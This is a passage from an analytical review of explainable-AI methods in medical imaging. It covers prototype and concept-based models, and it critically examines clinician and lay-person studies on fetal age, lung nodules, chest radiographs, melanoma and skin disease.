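| Patch from scan B | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Patch from scan C | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

The score for 28–30 weeks is 2.3 + 2.4 + 0.7 = 5.4, and the score for 30–32 weeks is 4.6 + 1.2 + 0 = 5.8, so the model predicts 30–32 weeks. It does so mainly because part of the new scan closely resembles part of scan A.

Training has three stages and doesn't require anyone to label parts of the images. First, the network and the prototypes learn together, which pulls patches towards prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from those of other classes. The software then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that there is a picture to show. Finally, it adjusts the weights.

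### What a built-in explanation guarantees

SHAP and Grad-CAM explain a finished model, which would give the same answer without them. ProtoPNet instead calculates its answer from comparisons with earlier images, so showing those comparisons explains what the model actually did. The loss in accuracy can be small. When Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on 200 species of birds, its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of ordinary networks of the same type.

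However, the model compares lists of numbers, not the pictures a clinician sees. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype models and found several problems with this kind of explanation. The pictures don't show whether the model matched two patches by shape, texture or brightness. A model can also rate two patches as very similar when they look nothing alike to people. The highlighted area may be the wrong one, because the numbers for one square of the grid can depend on parts of the image outside it. Retraining the same model may also produce different prototypes.

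Few developers of medical models have checked for such problems. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that use prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 of the models show part- or case-based explanations, and only four of those papers test whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

Prototypes do help developers, who can look through the whole set before anyone uses the model. Elhadri and colleagues describe a skin lesion model with a prototype showing the coloured stickers that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A picture of a sticker makes the model's shortcut obvious, but a shortcut shown as pale bone, as in the biased pneumonia model, would be much easier to miss.

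### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues adapted ProtoPNet to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Because ProtoPNet chooses between classes, they divided the period from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 ranges, most about two weeks wide. They also let a prototype count towards several ranges, since a 29-week skull looks much like a 31-week one. The model had 65 prototypes, too many to show, so they removed small weights until the top four, which clinicians saw, accounted for an average of 80% of the model's calculation.

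Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the UK took part. They judged 65 images in each of the three stages, which were at least a day apart.

| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
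| "I trust the algorithm" (out of 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (out of 5) | – | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Time per image (seconds) | – | 17.2 | 19.6 |

Confidence was the only measure in the table on which the explanation made a statistically significant difference. For the average error, p was 0.6. Nicolson and colleagues calculated this as if different people had taken part in each stage, which makes small effects harder to detect. Their paper also gives each person's change, and comparing participants with themselves gives a p of about 0.35. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so ten people are too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit or a small harm.

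The model's average error was 9.4 days. On average, participants would have done better by copying its estimate every time than they did with any of the help they received.

### Ten clinicians, different reactions

Six participants became more accurate when they saw the explanations and four became less accurate. Five of them show how varied the reactions were.

| Change in average error | Answers within the model's range, before and after explanations | Comment on the explanations |
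|---|---|---|
| −7.1 days | 49%, 98% | They improved "my level of trust and understanding" |
| −7.1 days | 29%, 37% | The algorithm was sometimes "completely off" |
| −1.1 days | 100%, 100% | "Helped in estimation" |
| +0.4 days | 100%, 100% | Proven accuracy is "as much explanation as I need" |
| +4.4 days | 97%, 69% | They "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" |

The first participant started following a model that was much better than they were, and the last stopped following it. The second improved as much as the first while still mostly disagreeing with the model. This participant said the algorithm suggested where to look, so the highlighted areas may have helped directly. The two who always answered within the model's range had little room to change.

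Participants whose error fell tended to rate the explanations as helpful (r = −0.74). A hospital couldn't use these ratings to decide who should see explanations, because participants gave them afterwards. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit, but with ten people, only a very strong correlation would have been detectable.

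The participants' comments suggest why some disliked the explanations. One didn't understand why the highlighted box was sometimes at the back of the head and sometimes at the front, when the new image was in a different position. The same person pointed out that part of the skull has too much interference to analyse by eye, "but maybe the algorithm can". Sonographers normally measure structures such as the head's circumference and look up the result on a growth chart. None of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before. By the end of the study, they were less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning for this task in their own practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3).

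The task was unfamiliar too, because the images came without measurements and nobody is trained to estimate fetal age by eye. This probably made participants more willing to accept the model's estimate. It may also have made the explanations harder to judge, since a clinician who doesn't know which features of a 30-week head matter can't easily tell whether the model is using good ones. Sonographers might react differently to explanations of a measurement they make every day.

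The fixed order of the stages adds another uncertainty. In the third stage, participants saw the same images and estimates as in the second. Some may have moved closer to the estimates because they had seen them before, and others may have been getting tired of the task. A comparison group that saw the estimates twice without explanations would have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations.

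### Was the reliance justified?

Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if a participant moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than their first answer, and does not move towards it otherwise. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images when participants saw only the estimate and 69.2% when they also saw explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

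This definition ignores how far people move. If a sonographer is five weeks out and the model is exactly right, moving one day towards the model counts as appropriate reliance. The measure also rewards people for always following a model that is usually right. If the model was closer to the truth on 80% of images, somebody who always moved towards it would score 80% without judging a single image. To show that an explanation improves judgement, researchers would need to find that people reject more of the model's worse estimates as well as accept more of its better ones.

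### Lung nodules: prototypes in radiologists' terms

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) tested a model whose explanations are closer to how its users think. The model, Proto-Caps, rates how likely a lung nodule (a small growth on a CT scan) is to be malignant, from 1 to 5. It first scores features that radiologists already use, such as how round the nodule is, how sharp its margin is and whether it has spikes. For each feature, it finds the most similar stored prototype and uses that prototype's score. It then bases the malignancy rating on the chosen prototypes. A radiologist can therefore see another nodule that the model treats as having the same kind of margin, and may notice that the two margins look different.

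Six radiologists in Ulm, Germany, judged 36 nodules. For 12 they saw the malignancy rating alone, for 12 they also saw the feature scores, and for 12 they saw the scores and the prototypes. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong in half of them.

When the model was right, the radiologists did best with both scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, the scores alone made little difference, but adding the prototypes made the radiologists less accurate. Their confidence in the model's wrong ratings also tended to rise as they saw more explanation, while their confidence in its right ratings stayed about the same. Ideally, explanations would raise confidence only in the right ratings.

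This is weak evidence, because each combination of format and correctness covered only six nodules. The formats also appeared with different nodules, so the nodules shown with misleading prototypes may have been harder. The radiologists saw a single flat slice with fixed contrast instead of a scan they could scroll through, and they had no patient history. Gallée and colleagues suggest these conditions may have made the radiologists easier to sway.

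Even so, explanations in terms that clinicians find natural may be more persuasive, including when the model is wrong. The fetal age explanations confused several people, and average reliance hardly changed. The radiologists in Ulm, by contrast, said that the features matched their own criteria and served as useful reminders.

The model's wrong ratings would do less harm in practice than in the experiment because there would be fewer of them. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) report in *Proto-Caps* that the model's rating is within one point of the radiologists' average for 93.1% of nodules. They nevertheless recommend using it mainly during development and testing. In the clinic, they would have it intervene only when its output suggests that a radiologist has missed a malignant nodule.

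They also argue that errors in the feature scores can reveal errors in the malignancy rating. A simple statistical model that used only which feature scores were right predicted with 94.1% accuracy whether the malignancy rating was right. Assuming that every rating was right would already give about 93% accuracy.

### Marking the finding or showing a typical case

A much larger experiment, published in 2024, compared two ways of explaining AI advice about chest radiographs to 220 physicians in the United States. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician was randomly assigned to one kind of explanation. One group saw boxes drawn around the relevant part of the patient's image. The other saw a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis from another patient, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

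Radiologists, not a working AI, prepared the advice and both kinds of explanation, so the typical images did not come from a part-prototype model or from software that retrieves similar images from an archive. Each physician read eight cases, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. They examined the radiograph first, then saw the advice and could accept, edit or reject it.

| | Marked region | Typical image |
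|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice (seconds) | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Time spent on wrong advice (seconds) | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Marking the region led to significantly more correct diagnoses when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, marking the region led to slightly fewer correct diagnoses, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Physicians also spent less time on the advice when the region was marked.

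The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure called "simple trust", which was high when physicians quickly agreed with the AI's answer. This is closer to reliance than to trust as an attitude. Marked regions raised simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong, so physicians may have been checking it less. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis, which suggests they didn't notice the explanation's influence.

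At face value, the accuracy figures mean that marking the region is better than showing typical images unless the AI is wrong more than about three quarters of the time. Marking the region led to 7.5 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases when the advice was right, and 2.5 fewer when it was wrong. But nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of explanation helped or hurt compared with none.

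The gap between the formats was widest for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly when shown a marked region and 46% when shown a typical image. A typical image comes from another patient, so it doesn't show which rib to examine. This fits the results for bleeding on brain scans, where locating the bleed is much of the task.

The physicians also saw a typical image of only the diagnosis that the AI suggested. In the strep throat experiment, where showing similar cases worked comparatively well, clinicians saw photographs of patients with and without the disease. One matching image can make a diagnosis look plausible, but a physician who is unsure whether a shadow is pneumonia or fluid from heart failure needs to see examples of both.

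## Melanoma: explanations in dermatologists' terms

A concept-based explanation names the features in an image, whereas a matching image from another patient leaves the clinician to work out what the two images have in common. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that gives concept-based explanations for melanoma, which causes most deaths from skin cancer. Dermatologists examine a suspicious spot through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier, and look for features such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. The system looks for such features in a photograph taken through the dermatoscope, classifies the spot as a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole), and names and outlines the features it detected.

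### From labelled images to a diagnosis

The researchers listed ten features that suggest melanoma and eight that suggest a nevus. Fourteen dermatologists then labelled 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions. They already knew each diagnosis from a biopsy, so they chose the features that explained it and drew around them.

A convolutional network learned from these labels by minimising a combined error:

L = L_C + 10 × L_A

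L_C is large when the network predicts the wrong features. L_A is large when the network's Grad-CAM map for a feature overlaps poorly with the area the dermatologists drew. L_A therefore penalises the network for finding "grey patterns" in the wrong place, even if the lesion has them.

Suppose the network gives a new lesion the scores below. The numbers are invented, and a feature counts as detected if its score is above 0.5.

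| Melanoma feature | Score | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Grey patterns | 0.84 | "Strong evidence", with an outline on the image |
| Black dots near the edge | 0.61 | "Some evidence", with no outline |
| White lines | 0.22 | Nothing |

The system diagnoses melanoma whenever it detects at least two melanoma features, so its answer here is "melanoma". A dermatologist can check this diagnosis feature by feature, which a heat map doesn't allow. If she looks for the black dots and finds only air bubbles, one melanoma feature remains, and by the system's rule the lesion is a nevus.

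The outlines are still Grad-CAM maps, drawn as polygons because dermatologists told the researchers that coloured maps hid the lesion. Training also rewarded the network for producing outlines like a dermatologist's, so a sensible outline is weaker evidence than it looks. In a more independent test, the researchers pasted pictures of rulers, which often appear in such photographs, onto the images. This changed the system's scores less than an ordinary network's. However, the researchers averaged the scores for all the features before measuring the change, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

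Giving explanations in dermatologists' terms did not make the system less accurate. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network of the same type.

### What the labels cost

One dermatologist labelled all 3,611 images, and the other 13 labelled between 200 and 300 lesions each. A developer working on another disease would need similar labelling, which is possible only if specialists in that disease share a vocabulary.

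Clinicians who use the same list of features may still apply it differently. In the experiment described below, clinicians chose features from a shared list, and Chanda and colleagues measured how much the choices of two clinicians overlapped for the same lesion. If one person picks grey patterns and white lines and another picks grey patterns and black dots, their overlap is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. The average overlap between clinicians was only 0.28. The overlap between clinicians and the system was 0.27, so the system agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

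A single labeller's habits can also affect the explanations the system shows. One of the 14 labellers chose "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that looks like a melanoma, for most of the nevi. This became the system's most common explanation for a nevus, and many clinicians in the experiment disagreed with it.

Some developers instead let software find and name the concepts, with odd results. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), one method's leading reason for a melanoma diagnosis was "magnesium" and another's was "cancer", which is circular. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), the automatically named concepts fell mostly on the lesion's border and the surrounding skin, although dermatologists pay most attention to the structures inside the lesion.

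### When the named features are not the whole reason

Concept bottleneck models predict concepts first and then use those predictions to reach an answer, but the concept scores often carry other information too. Suppose a model detects grey patterns correctly but scores them 0.95 when there is a ruler in the photograph and 0.85 when there isn't. If doctors mostly measure lesions that worry them, the part of the model that makes the diagnosis can learn that 0.95 means melanoma. The clinician sees "strong evidence of grey patterns" in both cases, which is accurate, but can't tell from it that the diagnosis depended on the ruler.

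Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it as:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

The model's internal version of the concept "grey patterns" leaks information if it reveals more about the diagnosis than the actual presence of grey patterns does. This can happen even when the model predicts concepts accurately. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes one check, which is to let the model use only concepts that are irrelevant to the task. If it still predicts well, its versions of those concepts must contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

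Counting features as simply present or absent, as the melanoma system does, limits leakage because scores of 0.95 and 0.85 are treated the same. But the system then can't use any sign of melanoma missing from the dermatologists' list. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such lists are nearly always incomplete, and that an accurate model often needs some leakage. That is a reasonable argument if accuracy is the goal, but with leakage, a clinician who checks every named feature may still not have checked the actual reason for the diagnosis.

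The group's second system, used in the eye-tracking study below, has a different form of this problem. The researchers gave it a separate output for the diagnosis so that it could learn from images without feature labels. The same network produces the named features and the diagnosis, but the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the features. A test for leakage might not reveal this. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one type of model because that model predicted its answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

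### More confidence and trust, but little change in accuracy

Chanda and colleagues tested the first system on 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees. Each person judged 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one repeated image. They did this three times, at least two weeks apart, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation. The researchers didn't tell them that the images were the same each time. Several of the numbers below come from the preprint of the same title (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023).

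| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas diagnosed as melanoma | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Nevi diagnosed as nevi | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas the clinician would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Nevi the clinician would leave in place | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (out of 10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
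| Trust in the system's diagnosis (out of 10) | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis alone raised clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation raised it by less than one more, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Even with both, clinicians were less accurate than the system.

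The rows on removal matter most to patients, because a melanoma that a doctor mistakes for a nevus but removes anyway is still treated. With the explanation, clinicians would have removed almost the same number of melanomas and about three more harmless nevi per hundred. The preprint gives no significance test for these rows, so the extra removals may be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a benefit.

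Confidence and trust did rise significantly. The paper reports increases of 12% and 18%, but the averages in the table rose by less than 4%. The larger figures were probably calculated by averaging the percentage change for each image, a method that exaggerates increases from low scores. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the average rating stays at 3.

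Clinicians trusted the system much more when they agreed with it (7.55) than when they disagreed (4.80). With explanations, their trust was almost the same whether the system was certain of its diagnosis (6.95) or uncertain (6.96). The phrases "strong evidence" and "some evidence" were meant to show clinicians when to be careful, but they don't seem to have made anyone warier of the uncertain diagnoses. The rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant, though the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 11 points.

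The same data suggest there may be better ways to use the system's diagnosis than explaining it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculated what would happen if a dermatologist and the AI judged each lesion independently and a second dermatologist decided whenever they disagreed. Accuracy was about three points higher than when dermatologists received the AI's advice. The method needed a second person for 22% to 49% of cases across the study's ten datasets.

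### The eye-tracking study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists and recorded where they looked. Each judged 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then again, at least two weeks later, with the diagnosis and an explanation. About two thirds took part online, where a webcam tracked their eyes, and 25 wore a dedicated eye-tracker.

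This time accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or about one more lesion diagnosed correctly for every two dermatologists. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The main results don't separate cases where the system's advice was right from cases where it was wrong, so the dermatologists may just have followed a fairly accurate system more often.

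The researchers used the number of fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point, as a sign of mental effort.

| Average fixations per lesion | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the system | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked more closely at lesions when they disagreed with the system, whether or not it gave an explanation. A confusing lesion could cause both the disagreement and the closer look, so this doesn't show that disagreeing made them look more closely.

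The researchers measured a lesion's difficulty by the entropy of the dermatologists' diagnoses, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. More difficult lesions drew slightly more fixations when dermatologists saw only the diagnosis (a correlation of 0.14). With explanations, the correlation was 0.13 in both the webcam group and the eye-tracker group, but 0.01 when the groups were combined. The eye-tracker recorded about twice as many fixations as the webcams did, so combining the groups may have hidden the pattern. The correlation of 0.01 therefore may not mean that explanations made difficult lesions less demanding.

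### Why accuracy rose in one study and not the other

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons. Participants in the eye-tracking study only had to diagnose the lesions, whereas those in the first study also rated their confidence and trust. The second system was more accurate (86.5% compared with 81%). It also showed only its most confident explanation, while the first listed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones.

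Another possible reason is that many of the dermatologists in the second study had probably used such explanations before. Both studies offered participants credit as collaborators, and more than 30 names appear on both papers.

But chance could easily explain the gap between the two results. The reported p-values imply that the true effect of the explanations was between a loss of about 1 point and a gain of about 3 in the first study, and a gain of between 0.6 and 5 points in the second. These ranges overlap a lot, and together the studies are consistent with a gain of one or two points.

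Even that gain may come partly from practice, because the explanation always came last, as in the fetal age experiment. The researchers cite evidence that radiologists rarely remember images they have seen before, but people can improve at a task without remembering individual images.

The melanoma studies also do not show that naming features is better than colouring regions, because no participant saw a plain heat map. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and found several in which concept-based or example-based explanations were associated with improvements in both objective measures and clinicians' opinions. The link between feature attribution and decisions was less clear. They also call the evidence "methodologically fragile". The melanoma studies are among the larger ones, and they found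 at most a small benefit.

### Is the extra effort a cost or a sign of checking?

Explanations added about three fixations per lesion. Fixations lasted 0.3 seconds on average, so this is roughly one extra second of looking. Even in a busy clinic, that is little added time if the explanations bring any benefit.

When the system was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference in fixations between the two stages. If the dermatologists had been using the explanations to check the system, we would expect the increase in fixations to be concentrated in these cases. The increase was also about the same whether or not the dermatologist agreed with the system, as we would expect if people were simply reading the additional text and looking at the outlines.

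Fixation counts can't show whether a dermatologist was comparing the outline with the lesion or was puzzled by the outline, because both may produce the same number. Eye-tracking studies of doctors prescribing have the same ambiguity. A more useful analysis would test whether the dermatologists who looked longest at the explanation of a wrong diagnosis were also the most likely to reject the diagnosis.

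## Skin disease: four formats tested on physicians and lay people

The melanoma studies compared one kind of explanation with the AI's diagnosis alone. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds and tested them on lay people as well as clinicians. The figures below come from the preprint, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title.

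Each participant saw the AI's advice in one of four formats:

- the prediction and the AI's confidence in it
- a Grad-CAM heat map
- three similar images
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can also process images

The researchers also varied when participants saw the advice. Human-first participants gave a diagnosis, saw the advice, and could then change their answer. AI-first participants saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer once the advice was no longer on screen. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of the eight combinations of format and order.

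Lay people and clinicians did different tasks.

| | Lay people | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 623 | 153 primary care physicians, 320 medical students |
| Task | Choose between melanoma and nevus | Type up to three possible diagnoses |
| Images per person | 12 | 12 |
| Images with right advice | 10 | 9.5 on average |
| Accuracy without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% (physicians' first answer) |

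Most of the images shown to clinicians were of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears by itself), Lyme disease, and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer that can look like eczema). The rest were drawn from a pool of 30 other conditions. Clinicians had only the photograph, without a patient history or physical examination, which helps explain why physicians rarely got the diagnosis right.

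The researchers picked images so that the AI would be right about 80% of the time. This was close to the real accuracy of the melanoma model used with lay people. But in ordinary testing, the model used with physicians correctly identified only 48% of images on average across the four main conditions, so physicians using it in practice would get correct advice much less often than they did in the experiment.

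### How the system finds similar images

Unlike a part-prototype model, which uses comparisons with earlier images to reach its answer, this system makes its diagnosis first and then searches for images to support it. The network that makes the diagnosis also turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software looks for training images whose lists point in nearly the same direction. It measures this with the cosine distance:

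distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. The distance is 0 when the lists are proportional and grows as they diverge.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, instead of the hundreds a real network would use, and a new lesion's list is (4, 3).

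| Stored image | Numbers | Distance from new lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Nevus A | (8, 6) | 0.00 |
| Melanoma B | (3, 4) | 0.04 |
| Melanoma C | (5, 0) | 0.20 |
| Melanoma D | (0, 5) | 0.40 |

If the AI predicts melanoma, the screen shows B, C and D. It leaves out A, the closest match, because the system shows only images with the predicted diagnosis. The pictures therefore support the AI's answer even when it is wrong. The real system also balances skin tone, choosing two images with the patient's tone and one with the opposite tone.

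*Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders* (2019) describes retrieval systems that instead find the most similar images whatever their diagnosis, and produce a ranked list of diagnoses from them. One of these systems was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier and better at recognising diseases missing from the network's training data. A clinician using such a system would see nevus A and might start to doubt the melanoma diagnosis.

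The software may match images that a clinician would not, perhaps because of their lighting or background. This can happen with either version, as it can with part-prototype models. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) calls this problem the semantic gap.

In 2020, an earlier experiment by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, compared three forms of AI advice on pigmented skin lesions: a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and retrieval of similar images. Only the probabilities for each diagnosis made people more accurate, according to the researchers' own account, *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*. But the experiment tested the three forms as alternatives, so it doesn't show whether similar images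 help someone who can already see the AI's diagnosis.

Probabilities also did well in a later paper, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, where they raised 41 clinicians' accuracy on seven kinds of lesion from 69% to 80%. That experiment did not compare them with any other format.

### Where the written explanations came from

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a classifier made the diagnoses and GPT-4V only explained them. The researchers sent GPT-4V the image with the classifier's diagnosis, even when that diagnosis was wrong, and asked it to explain the reason for the diagnosis in short bullet points. The explanation may therefore have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer.

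For instance, the classifier called one atypical nevus a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented features. More often, they cited features that were only partly present or hard to see. An atypical nevus, for example, can be slightly asymmetrical without being a melanoma.

The instructions given to GPT-4V probably made its text more persuasive. They limited it to criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have produced a confident tone. The lay version also had to follow the ABCDE rule, a melanoma checklist that starts with asymmetry, border and colour. Lay participants had learned this rule in a tutorial just before the test, and most of them knew no other criteria. People who had not had the tutorial might find the explanations less convincing.

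There is still a case for leaving the diagnosis to a specialised network, even though GPT-4V is now an old model. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) tested two of the most capable language models available in October 2026 on 200 biopsied lesions. Each diagnosed 42% correctly, compared with 62% for a much older type of network that Lynch had trained on skin images. A current language model could no doubt write more polished reasons for a wrong diagnosis than GPT-4V did, but Lynch's result suggests it would often fail to detect that the diagnosis was wrong.

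### Lay people followed written explanations, right or wrong

With AI advice, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all the improvement was on nevi. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed with each format. It covers the human-first participants, because only they gave an answer without help.

| | All advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
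| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats rank in the same order in every column. Those that helped more when the AI's advice was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if the explanations mainly made people follow the AI more.

The evidence for the ranking is modest. Written explanations did not differ significantly from the prediction alone when the advice was right (p = 0.18) or wrong (p = 0.11). The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written explanations than with the prediction alone, by 11.3 points (p = 0.03). Heat maps and similar images did not reliably change this gap.

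At face value, lay people got 4.8 more answers right per 100 images with written explanations than with the prediction alone when the AI's advice was right, and 6.5 fewer when it was wrong. They would therefore do better with written explanations than with the prediction alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But below about 61%, people with written explanations would do worse than people with no AI. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior researcher on the study, making a similar point about the overall gain: "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

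The quality of the written explanations seemed to matter little to lay people. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations raised accuracy by about 9 to 12 points more than similar images or heat maps did. Following the AI helped participants in these cases, but the poor explanations gave them no good reason to follow it.

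Written explanations also weakened the match between lay people's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that text is persuasive because it takes little effort to process. People have to interpret a heat map or compare similar images, whereas a paragraph gives them a finished argument. Someone who reads "irregular border" may also look back at the photograph and see one they hadn't noticed before.

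### Physicians gained most from the prediction alone, perhaps

Physicians' accuracy rose much more than lay people's. Physicians went from 11.5% to about 33% when only their first answer counted, and from 16.1% to about 60% when any of their three answers counted.

| | Gain, first answer | Gain, any of three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
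| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, which is true of their first answers. When all three answers counted, heat maps produced the largest gain. The 8-point gap in first answers between the prediction alone and written explanations was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 21 points worse with written explanations to 4 points better. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations, an average of only 19 each, so the experiment could not rank the formats reliably.

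Written explanations came last on both measures, which is some reason to suspect that they help physicians less. Most of the shortfall came from cases where the AI's advice was right. The gain there was 10 points smaller with written explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.11). When the advice was wrong, the two formats differed by less than 3 points. Physicians may have given the AI's answer less weight when a chatbot-like text came with it.

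The physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08), a significant difference. This could be useful because a physician who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

However, the p-value for the 0.49 correlation implies only about 26 data points, so the researchers probably used one average per physician. If so, the correlation shows that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, not that individual physicians knew which of their own answers to doubt. With so few data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.74. Comparing it with the correlation for unaided answers also doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

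### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to the AI's mistakes, and the summary of Zewe's article makes the stronger claim that clinicians "caught AI errors". The accuracy figures can't support either claim on their own, because physicians' accuracy was so low to begin with that it couldn't fall much.

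Suppose physicians receive wrong advice on 100 images, 12 of which they would have diagnosed correctly without the AI. If they replace their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's on half of the other 88, they have followed wrong advice 44 times, but their accuracy is still 12%. Even if they copied the AI on all 100 images, their accuracy would fall by only 12 points. Lay people's accuracy, which started at about 70%, could fall much further.

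The small number of cases makes this worse. With about 19 physicians per combination, each shown two or three wrong predictions, there were roughly 50 cases of wrong advice for each format. At 11.5% accuracy, physicians would have been right in only about six of them before they saw the advice. A format could have led physicians to change half of those six answers to wrong ones without the experiment detecting it.

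A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whether or not their own had been right. The researchers have the typed diagnoses needed to calculate this, but they report changes in accuracy instead. Their paper does include example images where physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

Physicians resisted correct advice. The AI was right on about 80 of every 100 images, and physicians' first answer was right on about 33, so they did not rank the AI's correct diagnosis first on at least 47 of those 80 images. They left it out of all three answers on at least 20. People who reject this much correct advice will also reject some wrong advice, even if they cannot tell the two apart.

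Zewe quotes Orson Xu, the lead researcher, explaining that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training. In this experiment, physicians' initial diagnoses were wrong almost nine times out of ten. The patient is no better off when a physician rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis but keeps their own wrong one.

#### What the medical students add

Xu and colleagues recruited the students to deal with the difference between the tasks. The students diagnosed the same kinds of images as the physicians, so the task can't explain any difference between these two groups. The researchers report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

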